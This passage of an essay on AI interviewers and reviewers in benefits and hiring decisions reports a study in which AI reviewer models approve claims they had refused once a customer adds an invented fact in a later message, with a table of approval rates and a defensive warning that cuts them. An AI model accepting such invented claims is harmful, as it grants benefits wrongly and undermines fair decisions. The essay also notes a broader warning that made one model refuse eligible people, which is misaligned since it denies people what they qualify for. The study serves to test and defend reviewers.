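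*A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how eHealth, a private insurance agency, turned to voice agents to handle heavy call volumes, especially when Americans enrol in Medicare plans. These calls come somewhat closer to a benefits conversation, but helping a customer shop for insurance is still quite different from finding out whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit.

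An agency could test AI interviews on claims that its software is about to refuse. It would randomly assign each claim to a call from an official, a call from a voice agent or an adaptive online form. Officials who had not spoken to the claimants would decide every case from the written answers, which avoids the problem in the hiring trial. The agency would later investigate a sample from each group, including people who never answered, to find out how many decisions of each kind were wrong.

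### When the reviewer is also software

An AI that also makes the decision has to judge the answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested whether AI reviewers keep track of which facts someone has verified. They wrote 130 requests across insurance, retail claims, university administration and banking that the reviewer should clearly refuse, such as an insurance claim with no proof of ownership. For each request, the reviewer received the written criteria, a sheet of verified facts with exactly one required item missing, and a note from the customer labelled "unverified".

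The researchers then had the customer supply the missing item with an invented claim. They either put it in the original request or sent the same words as a separate message after the reviewer had briefly acknowledged the request or refused it. They tested four models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, and ran a smaller set of tests on a frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol.

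The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model approved, counting only those it had refused before receiving the invented claim. In the last column, the model's instructions included a warning that anything the customer added after a decision was still unverified.

| Model | Claim in the request | Separate message | After a refusal | After a refusal, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
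| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 | 75 | 85 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 0.4 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46 | 62 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 28 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 8 | 14 | 22 | 0.4 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 44 | 43 | 80 | 62 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 51 | 94 | 95 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller models approved the claim more often in six of their seven settings when it came as a separate message after an acknowledgement. A repeat of the experiment confirmed the difference in four of them. The models may have treated the later message as newer than the records. When the models were told that someone had rechecked the records and found no change, a significant difference remained only for Seed with reasoning. Emotional appeals, insults and arguments without new facts had little effect.

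This matters for questioning because honest people also supply missing facts in a later message. In the earlier worked example, 35 of 700 ineligible claimants persuaded the reviewer. If 70 of the 700 instead invented a document after being refused, about 60 would succeed at DeepSeek's rate without reasoning, but only one or two would succeed with the warning.

But a broader version of the warning, covering everything the customer wrote, made Claude Haiku 5.5 refuse more people who qualified. Without reasoning, it approved 77% of requests where the verified facts confirmed the missing item, compared with 86% before the warning. The narrower warning worked less well if the reviewer had promised to consider further information. In that case, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 37% of the invented claims. A fair procedure usually includes such a promise, so an agency would need to test its defences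 with that promise included.

GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record shows that the weakness isn't inherent in AI reviewers. But the model also helped the researchers choose which cases were clear refusals, and they ran it only once per case. An agency with millions of claims to process might also choose one of the smaller models to save money.

The reviewers in this study had to approve or refuse at once and couldn't ask for a document. Yao and colleagues recommend having a system confirm new evidence before adding it to the verified facts. The claimant's message would then determine what the agency checks. Without this check, a reviewer that correctly ignores unverified claims will also turn away honest people whose proof nobody has looked at.

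### Knowing when the answers aren't enough

An AI interviewer also has to recognise when it doesn't have enough information. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) distinguishes missing evidence from negative evidence. A candidate who describes calming an angry customer but doesn't mention following up has left a gap, whereas one who describes shouting at the customer has given evidence of poor practice. Similarly, a procedural denial differs from a finding that someone is ineligible.

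Alsayed used 216 artificial interview answers to test several ways for software to recommend accepting a candidate, rejecting one or deferring the decision. A method that averaged scores and deferred middling cases produced 154 decisions, three of which differed from the reference judgment. A method that classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or missing produced 200 decisions, nine of which differed. Adding checks on quotations, and on whether rewording an answer changed the result, reduced the second method's totals to 184 decisions and seven differences.

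The rewording check shows the drawback of caution. It deferred 11 decisions that the software would otherwise have made, and ten of those had agreed with the reference judgments. These figures are weak evidence about real interviews, because the reference judgments came partly from AI and the answers were synthetic. They also don't measure the main advantage of a conversation, since the software could defer a decision but couldn't ask the candidate whether they had followed up.

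Asking another question helps only if it is the right one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent AI interviewer can still ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. Either fault could harm a claimant with poor English, whether the interviewer is software or a person.

### Applicants with AI of their own

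Claimants can use AI too, and how well an explanation is written may soon be a poor guide to whether it is true. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who can see candidates' records but must infer their other qualities from the candidates' own reports. Exaggerating takes effort, but less for people who are good at it. The employer can't tell who is good at exaggerating, and that skill doesn't make someone better at the job.

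Suppose each candidate has a true score and is willing to exaggerate it by up to some personal limit to get a job. The employer requires a reported score of 80. If nobody's limit is above 10 points, everyone who qualifies has a true score of at least 70. If AI raises everyone's limit to exactly 50, the employer can require 130 and still select people with true scores of 80 or more. But if some people's limits rise to 50 while others stay near zero, a candidate with a true score of 30 can reach the original requirement of 80, and one with a true score of 75 may not.

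It is therefore the differences in skill between applicants that make the reports less informative. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best hiring rule approaches one that relies on the record alone. This holds for any rule the employer could design, provided the effort it imposes on applicants has to be justified. For moderate differences, they propose accepting people with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding report. The report route fills a smaller share of the jobs as the differences grow.

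The model behind this result assumes that the employer can't check what people report, but a benefits agency often can. It could give little weight to an eloquent letter and a lot to a confirmed pension payment. Since AI could also help someone forge a pension letter, the safer check is to ask the pension office. Agencies that instead followed the result literally would go back to deciding from their own data, which is how many of the wrongful denials arose.

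AI can also help honest claimants express themselves. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court thought welfare recipients lacked help with writing, and a chatbot may now give them some of that help for free. It could tell a parent in a tax-credit audit which document is missing. Qian and Yu cite a study in which ordinary writing software increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

Agencies might try to avoid AI-written answers by talking to people. New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that a 15-second voice exchange takes less effort than filling in a text box and is much harder to delegate. That difficulty may not last, because a voice agent that can conduct an interview could presumably also answer one. Banning AI help with answers would be hard on people who can't easily speak for themselves, which is another reason to check the facts in an answer rather than who wrote or spoke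 it.

### What may remain human

Humans still do much of the checking of statements against outside evidence, mostly because that is how agencies currently work. Software can already compare an answer with payroll data, and a voice agent could call a school or landlord if the agency authorised the call and the person who picked up was willing to answer questions. Home visits still require a person. When there is no record or witness, as with some cleaning work paid in cash, neither software nor human officials can check the statement.

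The law and the organisation's own rules determine who can make exceptions. A human in the role may not have that authority, as with the bail staff who needed a supervisor's approval. Software also may not be able to recognise the cases that need an exception. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could follow the themes of a case over time but couldn't correctly identify which notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. The study recommends using them only to assist caseworkers. Newer models may do better, but someone would still have to give them the power to depart from a rule or have them refer the case to an official who has it.

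Accountability limits the use of software mainly through law. Where data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention, an agency can't meet its duties with an AI reviewer alone, however accurate. But that right doesn't determine who must ask the questions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) explains that California counties must send food-assistance applicants a notice giving the legal basis for each decision, and that applicants can use this notice to challenge the decision. Software could draft the notice, but the county would still have to defend the decision. In a challenge, a complete transcript of an AI interview might help both sides more than an official's brief notes of a call.

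Trust depends on current attitudes, which can change. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked 777 Americans in 2025 about decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. In three of the four scenarios, respondents significantly preferred a human decision-maker, often because they thought a person could understand the context and consider things that numbers leave out.

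78% of the Philippine job applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. They knew that a human would make the decision, so they may have cared less about who asked the questions. The firm may also have raised that figure by having the AI call people who hadn't chosen in time, explain how it worked and ask which interviewer they wanted. An agency could offer the same choice through a neutral message and let anyone switch to a human during the call, so that a claimant who distrusts the AI doesn't lose a benefit by hanging up.
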